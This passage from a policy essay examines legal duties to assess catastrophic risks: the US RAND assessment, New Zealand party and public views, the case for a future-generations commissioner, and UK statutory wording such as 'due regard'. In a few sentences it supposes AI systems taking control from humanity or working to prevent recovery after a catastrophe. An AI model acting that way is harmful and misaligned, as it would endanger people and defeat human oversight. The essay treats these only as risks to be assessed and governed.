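| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur; limited understanding of their global effects | Stable or falling |
| Asteroids and comets | A 3 km object about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Stable or falling |
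| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions; greater uncertainty about later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable | Rising |
| Pandemics | No single estimate | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
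| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |

AI was not the only hazard without a reliable probability. The probability range for nuclear war is too wide to be much use for planning. The lack of evidence on laboratory accidents means that an assessor would also struggle to replace the invented probabilities in the example of the ten virus laboratories with real ones.

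### Why AI was harder to assess than asteroids or volcanoes

An asteroid causes harm by hitting the Earth, and astronomers can calculate its orbit years in advance. AI has no comparable physical effect of its own, and Willis and colleagues describe it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. A terrorist group might use an AI system to help design a pathogen, or a system that helps run a power grid might fail in a way its operators did not notice. The size of the risk therefore depends on what people build and how they use it. A government also has to weigh the risk against AI's large benefits, whereas deflecting an asteroid involves giving up nothing useful.

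The researchers were most sceptical that AI systems could take control from humanity. They considered the likelihood over a century unknowable, and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They described existing accounts of such a catastrophe as thought exercises rather than concerns based on evidence.

This finding is weaker than it may appear, because a lack of evidence that something could happen is not evidence that it could not, especially when the technology is changing quickly. The footnote to the 30-year claim cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper that questions whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. Neither subject settles what AI systems will be able to do by the 2050s. But the people who fear a takeover also had little direct evidence in 2024, and the authors did not claim that the risk was zero.

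The assessment does report some experts' estimates of the risk from AI. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Two earlier surveys had produced figures of 5% and 2%. In a separate study, 80 participants, 32 of whom had expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If that last figure were accurate, an AI catastrophe would be about 25 times as likely as a supereruption over a similar period.

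Willis and colleagues treated these results as a guide to researchers' opinions and a reason for more study, but did not adopt any of the figures. This keeps guesses from looking like official measurements. But the Act calls for expert estimates, and expert opinion may be the only source of numbers for a risk with no history. A reader who wants to know whether AI deserves more attention than volcanoes gets a clear figure for volcanoes but only a general warning about AI.

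The lack of evidence also limited the advice. Willis and colleagues recommended research to reduce the uncertainty about these risks, and plans and strategies for hazards with adequate evidence. They suggested several ways to prevent or limit harm from AI, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety measures exist. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible routes to catastrophe were so unclear. Response and recovery are the main subjects of the strategy that the Act requires.

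This may be too pessimistic. The Act's strategy assumes failures of power, transport and communications whatever their cause, so stored food or backup communications could help after an AI-assisted cyberattack or a solar storm. They would be far less useful against an AI system that was working to prevent recovery.

### Whether the strategy and exercise followed

RAND announced the assessment in its newsletter on 31 October 2024. The department may have sent its formal report to the committees on a different date, since the Act requires a report to Congress but not its publication.

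Public documents do not show whether the department and FEMA have produced the strategy. FEMA describes annexes to the response and recovery plan on food and agriculture, power outages, oil and chemical incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, and biological incidents. Each deals with a particular emergency, while the Act's annex must cover the near-total failure of ordinary services. FEMA also withholds some of its plans for security reasons, including the entire prevention plan, so the annex may exist even if it is not public. The legal requirement remains in force, and PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* shows it in the federal code in September 2026.

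The exercise the Act requires is just as hard to trace. FEMA runs national exercises under an older law, and a Congressional Research Service report of July 2026 describes one that tests the response to a major cyber incident. The government does not publish the results of these exercises, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. A cyber exercise could test some of the abilities the Act's strategy covers, such as coordination between agencies when communications fail, but that would not make it the required exercise.

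President Trump set up a council to review FEMA in January 2025, and many of the agency's staff left through voluntary workforce reduction programmes over the following year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported problems with FEMA's staffing for more than a decade. It also found that the recent reductions had caused a "loss of leadership and institutional knowledge", according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. The department told GAO that FEMA would not begin work on a new strategic plan until it had a confirmed administrator, and the Senate did not confirm one until August 2026.

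GAO's findings concern FEMA as a whole and do not show that work under the 2022 Act stopped or slowed, but it is reasonable to expect some effect. FEMA has lost experienced planners and must respond to hurricanes and wildfires every year, so it has strong reasons to postpone a strategy for an event that may never happen, particularly when the strategy has no deadline.

### Whether the AI findings are still current

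The government does not appear to have updated the AI findings since 2024. The Act does not require another report until about 2033, although the department could commission one earlier. Some of the policies cited in the 2024 assessment are no longer in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of them, a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to share safety test results with the government.

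RAND researchers have continued to study the subject outside the Act. *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a RAND web page about the center's current work, features a September 2026 paper on US strategy for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. RAND introduces the paper there by saying that a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible. This is a noticeable change from the scepticism of 2024, though RAND researchers need not agree with one another. A member of Congress who relied only on the statutory assessment would not learn of this change.

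The duty led to a public assessment that covers AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Willis and colleagues state that the department and FEMA requested it to comply with the Act, so it probably would not have appeared in this form without the law. But the assessment was late, gave no public estimate of the total risk, and was not revised when the technology changed.

The assessment had a fixed deadline and produced a clear public result, while the strategy had no deadline and its progress is uncertain. The deadline may explain this difference, but one case is not enough to establish that. The strategy would have been slower even with a deadline because it needs agreement between many agencies, whereas a single research team could write the assessment from published studies.

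### New Zealand's political parties and a similar Act

In mid-2023, before the first American report was due, Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues asked the five parties in New Zealand's parliament whether they would favour a similar law. They explained that the law could cover climate change, nuclear war and "out-of-control artificial intelligence". They published the answers in *Where do the parties stand?* (2023), before that year's general election.

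Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori interests, was the only one to say it would consider such a law. The National Party and the Green Party had no plans to introduce one, though the Green Party recognised the need for long-term planning and promised to approach pandemics and other disasters in the same way as climate change. Labour, then in government, described its work on emissions and infrastructure but did not answer the question, and neither did ACT, a free-market party.

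The researchers' second question was how each party would make the country more resilient to long-term global risks. Four of the five parties mentioned climate change, and several of them cited policies on infrastructure or adaptation. National replied that economic growth mattered most, because it would pay for resilient infrastructure. ACT said it had no views on the risks of nuclear war or out-of-control AI. No party expressed concern about AI, even though the researchers had mentioned it in their first question.

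Wilson and colleagues concluded that the parties did not yet see global catastrophic risks as a distinct category that needs systematic attention. They suggested that governments may be unable to deal with such risks without institutions that look for them. They also noted that the country's Productivity Commission had recommended a parliamentary commissioner for future generations.

The answers fit that conclusion, but they are weak evidence of outright opposition. Most were only a sentence or two long, and New Zealand had just suffered a run of severe storms, which probably made the parties think first of climate change. A party could also reject a new Act because it preferred to assess the same risks under existing law. RAND's assessment was still more than a year away, so none of the parties could judge the American law by its results.

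## Should a commissioner for future generations be given this duty?

The American law shows that a legislature can order an assessment of existential risk and receive one, but people disagree about whether a future-generations commissioner should have a similar duty. Supporters argue that few officials have a strong reason to look for such dangers, and that extinction is the worst thing that could happen to the people a commissioner represents. Many opponents agree that the risks deserve attention but doubt that this office, or any broad legal duty, would reduce them.

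### People who have no vote

A government that prevents a catastrophe may get little credit for it, because many of the people it protects live abroad or won't be born for decades. Jones and colleagues argue that political leaders therefore have too little reason to act, since their country pays for the precautions while the whole world benefits. If Britain spent £1 billion on detecting engineered pathogens, British taxpayers would pay the whole bill, but people in France and India would be safer too. Each government is tempted to spend less and rely on the others.

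In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2021), Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour member of the House of Lords, suggested that it may simply be human nature for ministers to give little thought to decisions whose results will appear long after they leave office. Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection of essays on long-term policy, lists several causes of short-termism, including election incentives, uncertainty about the future and "time inconsistency", which means abandoning a long-term plan once its costs arrive.

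A commissioner does not have to win the next election, so the office avoids one of these pressures. A duty to assess could also reduce some of the uncertainty. It would do little to reduce the temptation to leave the spending to other countries, although those countries could also use a published assessment.

### Risks that no department owns

Some catastrophes would affect so many parts of government that no department takes full responsibility for them. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, give the example of a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, which could badly harm New Zealand even if no bomb fell there. A long breakdown in trade could leave farmers without fuel for their machinery, while a colder climate reduced what they could grow. The defence ministry might study the war, the energy ministry the fuel and the agriculture ministry the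 harvest, without anyone working out whether the country could feed itself. An engineered pandemic that began with help from an AI system would raise similar problems for officials in health, technology and security.

Ministers also have little personal reason to prepare for an event that will probably not happen while they are in office. For example, using invented figures, a country of 5 million people might face a 0.1% chance each year of an event that would kill 10% of them.

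- The event would kill 500,000 people. Multiplying that by 0.1% gives an average of 500 deaths a year.
- The country has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the event in any one year. Its chance of avoiding it two years running is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, which leaves a 0.2% chance that the event happens.
- Multiplying 0.999 by itself 25 times gives about 97.5%, so the chance of the event within 25 years is about 2.5%.

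The table repeats the calculation with a probability ten times lower. The calculation assumes that the chance stays constant from year to year, though for a new technology it could rise.

| Chance each year | Average deaths a year | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 25 years | Chance within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.02% | 0.25% | 0.8% |

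With the higher probability, a minister who expects to serve for two years can ignore the risk and have a 99.8% chance of leaving office before the event happens. A child born in the same country has about a 1 in 13 chance of seeing it by the age of 80. In almost every year nobody dies, so the average of 500 deaths a year never appears in official statistics and no bereaved families demand an inquiry.

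The lower probability could change what the government should do. Suppose that preparations costing $20 million a year would prevent a tenth of the deaths. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, they save an average of 50 lives a year at $400,000 each. If it is 0.01%, they save an average of five lives a year at $4 million each, and the country might save more people by spending the money on hospitals or safer roads. An assessment that could distinguish these two cases would be very useful, but the evidence on new technologies may not be good enough for that.

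### Extinction and people not yet born

The worked example counts only deaths among people alive at the time, but a commissioner for future generations has an additional reason to care about extinction. If a catastrophe killed 90% of the people in the country of 5 million, the 500,000 survivors could have descendants for thousands of years, whereas extinction would leave no future generations for a commissioner to represent. An emergency planner who considered only the death toll would treat the two outcomes as fairly similar, because extinction would kill only about 11% more people.

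Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, calculated that if New Zealand's population stayed at six million, about 75 trillion people would live there over the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. The same method gives about 75 million lives over the next 1,000 years.

People disagree about how much those lives should count. On some "person-affecting" views, an act can be wrong only if it affects somebody, and future people do not exist yet. Boyd and Wilson respond that a policy that will predictably kill people in 300 years still seems wrong, even though nobody can say today who the victims will be. This example supports protecting future people from harm, but it does not fully answer the objection in the case of extinction, which would also prevent people from being born. Someone could consistently believe that killing a future person is wrong but that preventing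 a person's existence harms nobody.

Another approach is to give future lives less weight the later they occur, as economists do with money. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth of a life today, and a life in 300 years for about one part in 7,000. In their 2018 article, Boyd and Wilson report that most authors on justice between generations oppose discounting lives, but suggest that governments might apply a moderate rate until they have consulted the public.

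Extinction could also matter to living people for reasons other than their own deaths. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose work Boyd and Wilson discuss, argues that many activities would lose their point if humanity were about to end. A scientist might see little reason to start work on a cure that will take a century to find. On this view, even people who care only about the present have a reason to want later generations to exist.

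To create a duty to assess, a legislature only needs to believe that future lives have some value and that extinction is likely enough to be worth studying. It does not need to go as far as the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. In an essay summarised by Cargill and John, they argue that, if future people matter as much as present ones, improving the long-term future is vastly more important than anything we can do to improve the world today.

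### Whether familiar problems push out extreme ones

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites research suggesting that this leads people to neglect new risks and very rare disasters.

Even officials whose job is to plan for the long term can make the same mistake. In August 2025 the New Zealand government published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson welcomed its emphasis on preparing early, but found that it concentrated on familiar natural hazards and gradual climate change and left out many of the global risks that could do the most harm, including nuclear war. The Welsh commissioner has likewise written about AI mainly as a matter for public services.

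A general duty to protect future generations permits work on catastrophic risks, but other subjects will usually seem more urgent. This is the main argument for naming those risks in a commissioner's duty. Jones and colleagues studied six institutions and found that only Israel's commission had a mandate to consider risks from technological development. Its responsibilities covered 12 policy areas, including science and technology, and the explanatory notes to the law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering.

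The comparison is less clear than they suggest. They say themselves that Finland's parliamentary committee must also cover what technological development means for society, which could easily include its risks. They also cite no assessment of a catastrophic risk by the Israeli office, which closed after one five-year term, so the Israeli case shows that a law can cover technological risks but not that such a law leads a commissioner to investigate them. The American assessment is better evidence that a law can have this effect, because it covered every hazard named in the law, though no others.

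### What New Zealanders think

The public may be more interested in these risks than politicians are. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults, with results weighted to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity.

In the survey, Kerr and colleagues found that 66% of respondents supported the government developing specific plans for catastrophic risks, such as a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere or the release of a bioengineered disease. They found that 60% supported a dedicated public commission to monitor extreme risks to New Zealand, such as bioweapons, nuclear war and rogue AI, and publish its findings. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. The descriptions of both proposals follow the University of Otago's paraphrase.

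A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the majority for a commission. Support for government planning increased with age, education and income, and trust in scientists was the strongest predictor. There were no major differences by political orientation, which is encouraging for supporters because Jones and colleagues found that cross-party support helps institutions for future generations survive.

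The survey is weaker evidence for the duty discussed here. As the university describes it, the proposal was for a body dedicated to monitoring extreme risks, whereas a commissioner would also deal with transport, health and the environment. The descriptions mention no cost, and many people will support a new agency if they do not have to choose between it and spending on health care. When the Welsh commissioner asked people about their priorities, health and social care came near the top. Two of the researchers who ran the survey had proposed a commissioner for extreme risks before publishing it, so a survey by researchers with no stake in the idea would be useful.

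Kerr and colleagues suggest that the undecided quarter may know little about these risks, think that preparation is hopeless, distrust the government or have more pressing worries. They recommend citizens' assemblies and focus groups to find out. Such groups could compare a commission with other uses of the same money, which would be a better test of support.

### Whether ordinary risk bodies could do the work

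The worked example's average of 500 deaths a year counts only people alive at the time. A government can therefore take the risk seriously without a theory about future generations, and could give the work to the officials who already plan for emergencies. They usually have more staff than a commissioner and better access to secret information. Boyd and Wilson noted in 2018 that protecting living people from extinction also protects the generations that would follow them.

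The British government made a related argument about the future-generations bills then before the House of Commons. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks the UK Parliament, it said that several existing laws already helped it think long-term. It also had reservations about the bills' broad scope.

Emergency planners could do this work, but many have not. Boyd and Wilson (2025) argue that national risk assessments systematically omit the largest risks. They cite their earlier finding that these risks deserve much more attention even when counting only harm to people alive today and discounting later harm. If that is correct, planners neglect these risks out of habit or because of poor incentives, and a better philosophical argument would not change that.

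This reply supports a legal duty on somebody, but not necessarily on a commissioner. Parliament could order the emergency planners to include the missing risks, as Congress did in the United States, or appoint a chief risk officer. A commissioner would be most useful as an independent check on what the planners leave out, particularly extinction risks, which matter more to future people than to an ordinary planner.

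Political pressure can also work without a new duty. Cargill and John credit an all-party group of British parliamentarians with pushing Parliament to set up a select committee on risk assessment. The group had used only about one year of full-time staff work. Cargill and John run a philanthropic organisation that promotes long-term policy, so they may overstate the group's influence. A parliamentary committee can lose interest or close, whereas a statutory duty would continue until Parliament repealed it.

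### The cost to the rest of the office

A commissioner's office is small, and a new duty would take people away from its other work. A hypothetical office of 30 that moved six staff to catastrophic risks would lose a fifth of its capacity for work such as helping councils plan for floods or health boards prepare for an ageing population. The six would also need scientific and security expertise that the office may not have.

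Parliament could pay for the extra work, and some of it would also help with ordinary problems. Boyd and Wilson point out that most global catastrophes would interrupt the supply of goods and services to New Zealand. Local sources of food and fuel, along with backup communications, would help whatever caused the interruption, including an ordinary storm. Measures against a single technology, such as tests of AI models, would help less with ordinary problems.

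The office could also lose political support. Jones and colleagues write that institutions of this kind with substantial power soon meet resistance from politicians, as in Israel and Hungary, but those that politicians tolerate may be too weak to protect future generations. They recommend starting with research, monitoring and advice. A duty to assess fits that recommendation because it gives the commissioner no power to block anything.

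Giving advice can also put an office at risk. In 2010 the British government decided to close its Sustainable Development Commission, which could advise and criticise but had no statutory independence. Jones and colleagues think the commission's criticism of government policy probably contributed to the decision, though they say the exact reasons are unclear. A commissioner who reported that ministers had failed to prepare for an engineered pandemic might face similar hostility, and the office's work on other subjects would suffer. Statutory independence would give some protection, since ministers would need Parliament's approval to abolish the office.

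### The dispute over Lord Bird's bill

Larks and John_Myers (2022) criticised Lord Bird's bill in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, posted in March 2022, shortly after the bill had passed the House of Lords. The post appeared on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They shared the bill's aims and wanted governments to do more about existential risk. But they saw no compelling evidence that a law requiring long-term thinking would produce it, and thought the bill could significantly damage people's welfare now and in the future. A campaigner who had worked on the bill replied at length.

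He agreed that the bill's supporters had no compelling evidence it would work as planned, because nobody yet knows how to fix political short-termism. But he thought the problem was important enough to justify trying something similar, and that the warning of significant damage was overstated. He found the evidence from Wales mixed, with some signs of a better long-term culture among policy-makers.

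The campaigner also conceded much of the criticism of the drafting. Lord Bird's staff had written most of the bill without professional legal drafters. They used the Welsh Act as a template and added as many ideas from elsewhere as possible to attract supporters, which he thought made the bill worse but more popular. The bill had five kinds of oversight, which he considered excessive: a parliamentary committee, a new commission, two existing public bodies and the courts. He also regretted that it set no date for evaluating whether it had worked.

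He had never expected this version to become law, but saw it as a way to start a debate. He said that more than 70 MPs and more than 40 members of the House of Lords supported it. One of the critics answered that they had no objection to campaigning, but that the text's faults still mattered because a later government might use it as a starting point.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill should name existential risk. Larks and John_Myers thought the subject so important, and so neglected, that the main clauses should mention it. The campaigner replied that the omission was deliberate. Adding the section on risks had been his biggest contribution to the draft, and staff at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had advised him to write "global risks" rather than "existential risks". He believed they wanted to avoid the associations of the latter term.

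Jones and colleagues, who worked with the same centre, recommend an explicit mandate. A less alarming phrase may win votes in Parliament, but it also makes the most extreme risks easier to leave out, as clause 16 shows. The drafter has to judge whether any extra votes are worth that loss.

### Capture, paperwork and delay

Larks and John_Myers expected a new commission to face the same political pressures as any other public body. The bill required a public consultation on national goals, and they predicted that better-off and more influential people would dominate it. Catastrophic risks would then receive little attention unless those people already cared about them. The campaigner replied that the bill was not meant to remove politics from government or to decide which long-term goals it should pursue.

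That reply does not help much with catastrophic risk, because a commissioner free to choose any goal may never choose to work on it. The critics made a more useful proposal, which was that anyone whose main aim is to reduce existential risk should design an institution specifically for that purpose. Giving a commissioner a specific duty would partly achieve this, because later commissioners could not drop the subject without breaking the law.

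A determined commissioner could also do harm. In *All of John_Myers's Comments + Replies*, John_Myers said he could imagine many circumstances in which someone claiming to speak for future generations would make them worse off. For instance, a commissioner might campaign against all research on dangerous viruses and so delay a vaccine that later generations will need. A duty to assess limits this danger because ministers still make the decision.

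A contributor to *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* preferred a single agency to the courts for enforcing assessments of long-term effects, because a government can replace an agency head who makes unreasonable judgements. Ministers could use the same power to remove a commissioner whose findings they disliked.

Officials might also meet the duty's formal requirements without changing anything. Larks and John_Myers noted that the British government already published risk assessments before COVID-19, and that these had proved totally inadequate for a pandemic that fell well within the two years they covered. They attributed this to short-term political pressure on the bodies that publish such reports. They also criticised the bill's requirement to report spending on prevention, which they thought was broad enough to cover almost any public spending. A department could report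 billions in such spending without having achieved anything.

Jones and colleagues had a similar worry about symbolic measures, and rejected an annual parliamentary day for future generations because it could make politicians complacent and undermine year-round work. An assessment every few years could have the same effect if nobody had to respond to it. The American experience supports this concern, since the assessment was published but there is no public sign of the strategy that should have followed. Giving the duty to a commissioner would avoid having ministers judge their own preparations, but it would still produce only a report, and any improvement would depend on what ministers did with it.

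The critics' most serious practical objection was delay. Larks and John_Myers feared that vague duties would give opponents of new roads, railways and power lines another way to stop them. They cited a cancelled Welsh motorway, whose expected benefits they put at 2.2 times its costs. They also thought that extra requirements on government purchasing could increase existential risk by slowing the response to a new danger.

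The campaigner accepted, with some reservations, that five kinds of oversight could obstruct useful projects. But he argued that better long-term planning could lead to more infrastructure. He also pointed out that departments could skip most procedural requirements if they explained why.

Whether an assessment is worth the delay depends on what it changes. Suppose the ten virus laboratories in the earlier example would develop vaccines that save 1,000 lives a year, and an assessment postpones their opening by six months. The vaccines would then save 500 fewer lives. On the earlier invented figures, the laboratories also cause an average of 8,000 deaths a year through the small chance of a global pandemic. If the assessment leads to stricter containment that halves this risk, it saves an average of 4,000 lives a year and the delay is worthwhile. If it changes nothing, the 500 lives are lost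 for no benefit.

A commissioner's periodic assessment need not delay any project, because ministers can approve projects while it is under way. The objection about delay applies mainly to a law requiring a separate assessment before each decision.

A disagreement about the burden of proof lay behind these arguments. The campaigner wanted strong evidence before accepting that the government should leave a known problem alone, and he listed areas where he thought long-term planning had gone well, including flood defence, financial stability and nuclear decommissioning. John_Myers, replying for the critics, thought governments often make bad long-term plans, citing British attempts since the 1930s to move jobs away from the most productive parts of the country. He preferred to try the bill's approach first in a few sectors, or with a random selection of mayors, and compare the results.

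A narrow duty to assess would avoid many of the features the critics disliked, because it would not need new national goals, a role for the courts or a test for every public project. It would also concentrate on a few technologies, which is closer to the approach they favoured. Parliament could treat the duty as a trial by requiring one assessment and then reviewing whether anyone had used it. Evidence that such laws work would still be lacking at the outset, but a trial would provide some evidence of whether they do.

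### Uncertain numbers with official approval

A commissioner who publishes a probability may make a guess look like a measurement. In the worked example, changing the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the average deaths from 500 to 50, and for many technological risks experts' estimates of the probability differ by more than a factor of ten. Newspapers would probably report the commissioner's figure without the uncertainty, and ministers might move money because of that figure.

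Hidden assumptions can have effects just as large. Boyd and Wilson complain that national risk assessments rarely justify their choice of time period, discount rate or scenarios, although these choices can change which risks appear most important. They also cite research showing that neighbouring countries in the European Union assess cross-border risks very differently. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the countries, but a pandemic or volcanic ash cloud is much the same on both sides of a border.

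The danger is greatest when an assessor includes the distant future. Multiplying New Zealand's 75 trillion possible future lives by a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 75,000 lives, many times the 500 deaths in the worked example. For a risk with no history, nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet under this method that difference decides whether the risk outweighs everything else or hardly matters. An assessor could avoid this by reporting the expected harm to living people separately and giving a range instead of a single figure.

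Refusing to estimate these risks also has drawbacks. A government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing engineered pandemics or AI catastrophes, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were negligible. Publishing a range of 0.01% to 0.1% a year, with the assumptions behind it, would at least allow other experts to challenge that decision.

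## How could the duty be worded?

The most reliable wording would require a named office to assess specified risks and publish the results by a fixed date. A judge can easily tell whether the assessment exists, covers the specified risks and came out on time. Phrases such as "have due regard to" oblige a decision-maker to think properly about a risk but leave them free to give it little weight. Broad duties to protect future generations have done badly in court, as the Welsh cases show. The drafter must also decide how much harm an event must threaten before the duty applies. Existing definitions range from 50 deaths or serious injuries to human extinction.

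### Six forms of words

The table lists six common wordings in order of how demanding they sound. British courts enforce such duties mainly through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely.

| Wording | A law that uses it | What a court would require |
|---|---|---|
| May consider | Welsh Act, section 19: the commissioner may carry out research | Nothing, unless ignoring the subject would be irrational |
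| Have regard to | Health and Social Care (Quality and Engagement) (Wales) Act 2020, section 15: NHS bodies and the views of a patients' body | Real consideration, with the weight left to the decision-maker |
| Have due regard to | Equality Act 2010, section 149 | Rigorous and open-minded consideration before the decision |
| Give due consideration to | Children Act 1989, section 22: councils and the wishes of children in their care | Real consideration; no separate established test |
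| Assess and publish | Climate Change Act 2008, section 56: a report to Parliament on climate risks every five years | A document of the required kind, based on proper analysis |
| Take all reasonable steps | Welsh Act, section 3: public bodies and their well-being objectives | Action, though a court would rarely overrule the body's choice of steps |

Sales (2010), then a High Court judge, divided the matters that might bear on a public body's decision into those it must consider, those it must ignore, and those it may consider if it thinks fit. A law saying that a commissioner "may" assess catastrophic risks would put them in the last group. A commissioner with only this power could spend a whole term on transport and housing without breaking the law. The wording would still help by removing any doubt that the office can spend money on the subject.

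A duty to "have regard to" a subject requires a public body to consider it. Under the 2020 Act, Llais, which represents people who use health and social care in Wales, can send its views to an NHS body, which must have regard to them. In *Lowri Evans, R (on the application of) v Aneurin Bevan University Local Health Board* (2025), Turner heard a challenge to a plan to replace two air ambulance bases in mid and north Wales with one. The claimant argued, among other things, that the NHS had not had regard to what Llais told it. Turner dismissed the claim, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judicial review over reorganisation of air ambulance services in Wales fails* (2025).

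Under official guidance on the same Act, NHS bodies should also respond to the points Llais raises and report what they did about them. Requiring public bodies to respond in this way would probably help a commissioner more than a slightly stronger verb, because "have regard to" allows a public body to read a warning and then set it aside. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, point out that a decision-maker may give a required consideration no weight, as long as that is rational. A health board could therefore read an assessment of engineered pandemics and lawfully set it aside because it judged other problems more pressing.

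### What "due regard" requires

The best-known duty of due regard is in the Equality Act 2010. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. The law firm Kingsley Napley lists six principles that the High Court identified in a 2008 case called *Brown*, which concerned an earlier version of the duty:

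- The decision-maker must know that the duty exists.
- They must comply with it before and during the decision, because a justification written afterwards is not enough.
- They must consider the matter in substance, with rigour and an open mind.
- They cannot delegate the duty to someone else.
- The duty continues after the decision.
- It is good practice to keep a record of how they considered the matter.

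According to a summary of the judgment in *Brown, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, the decision-maker also need not mention the duty expressly, though doing so leaves less room for argument. If a similar duty covered catastrophic risk, a minister could ask officials to analyse the ten virus laboratories in the earlier example, but the minister would have to consider the analysis personally before approving the funding.

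A government can lose in court if it breaches a duty to have due regard. In *Bracking* (2013), disabled people challenged a decision to close a fund that helped them live independently. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland quotes the Court of Appeal's warning that a decision-maker is in difficulty without evidence of a "structured attempt" to focus on the details. The government lost and reconsidered. The duty improved the procedure, but the government still closed the fund in 2015.

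For new technologies, the most useful part of the case law may be the duty to find missing information. *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, a 2020 Court of Appeal judgment, concerned police use of automated facial recognition. The court held that a public body that lacks relevant information has a duty to get it. South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer's wish to keep its data confidential did not excuse the force. A minister who funded an AI project without knowing anything about the developer's safety tests might be in a similar position.

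A duty to have due regard does not guarantee a written assessment, so a minister might comply without publishing anything. In *R (Domb) v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC*, reproduced by Legal Action Group, the court held that the equality duty then in force required no formal impact assessment, only the regard "appropriate in all the circumstances". Courts may also accept any kind of evidence that a decision-maker complied. In a case about a pupil's exclusion from school, reported by ICLR, the court treated the head teacher's compliance as a question of fact and did not insist on a written reference to the duty.

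Some lawyers also think judges have interpreted the phrase too broadly. One criticism, published by Legal Action Group, is that courts impose requirements that do not appear in section 149, such as awareness of the duty. A legislature that copied "due regard" into a law on catastrophic risk would gain much of this case law but could not be sure which parts a judge would apply.

Section 19 of the Environment Act 2021, which requires ministers to have due regard to a statement of environmental principles when they make policy, gives some idea of how the duty could be worded. In December 2023 a minister published a policy discouraging English councils from setting higher energy standards for new homes than the national ones. She had no section 19 assessment when she approved it, although her predecessor had received one on a draft. Officials wrote a new assessment two months later, and the government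 kept the policy. A campaign group challenged the policy and lost in both the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2025 (*R (on the application of Rights: Community: Action Limited)*).

The High Court judge thought the equality and environmental duties were very different, partly because environmental effects are often more complex, but she still required substance, rigour and an open mind. The Court of Appeal accepted that the minister had breached the duty in December and said the later assessment could not erase that breach, but it let the policy stand because that assessment was adequate and made in good faith. Late compliance would be more harmful if the decision were hard to reverse, for example if scientists had already begun work with dangerous viruses. A law on catastrophic risk should therefore state that the assessment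 must come before the commitment.

### Whether "due consideration" means something different

"Due consideration" does not appear to have a settled legal meaning. The Children Act 1989 requires councils to give "due consideration" to the wishes and feelings of children in their care, in the light of each child's age and understanding. The council must think seriously about the child's views, but it decides how much weight to give them. No leading case seems to have turned the phrase into a general test comparable to the *Brown* principles.

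Judges also use similar language when it does not come from a statute. Nation.Cymru's *Judge warns council over plans to close rural Welsh-language school* reports that in June 2026 a judge told Carmarthenshire council to give "conscientious consideration" to alternatives to closing a school with 32 pupils. He was describing a proper decision-making process, so his words do not help define "due consideration" in a different law.

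A drafter who wants the *Brown* principles to apply should therefore write "due regard". If Parliament chose "due consideration" instead, a minister's lawyers could argue that the different wording showed a different intention, and the courts might take years to settle the question.

### Duties to assess and duties to act

A duty to assess requires analysis as well as thought. Solicitors Journal's *Wild Justice v Dartmoor Commoners' Council* describes a dispute about overgrazing on the Dartmoor commons. A proper assessment there needed numbers and qualitative judgement. It had to cover how many animals farmers were entitled to graze, how many they actually grazed, how this varied by season, and the condition of the land. An equivalent assessment of the virus laboratories would need data on past escapes and a judgement about how well staff follow procedures.

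A requirement to publish makes such a duty easier to enforce. Stokes and Smyth call the Welsh duty to set and publish well-being objectives "hard-edged", because a public body has either done it or not. But the courts are much less willing to judge whether a published document is good enough. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK government, found that the third national climate adaptation programme fell far short of what was needed. An environmental organisation and two individuals challenged the programme in court, arguing among other things that the minister had misread the legal requirement to set "objectives" (PTSR, 2025). The High Court dismissed the claim. A careless assessment of AI risk could likewise survive a legal challenge if it contained everything on the statutory list.

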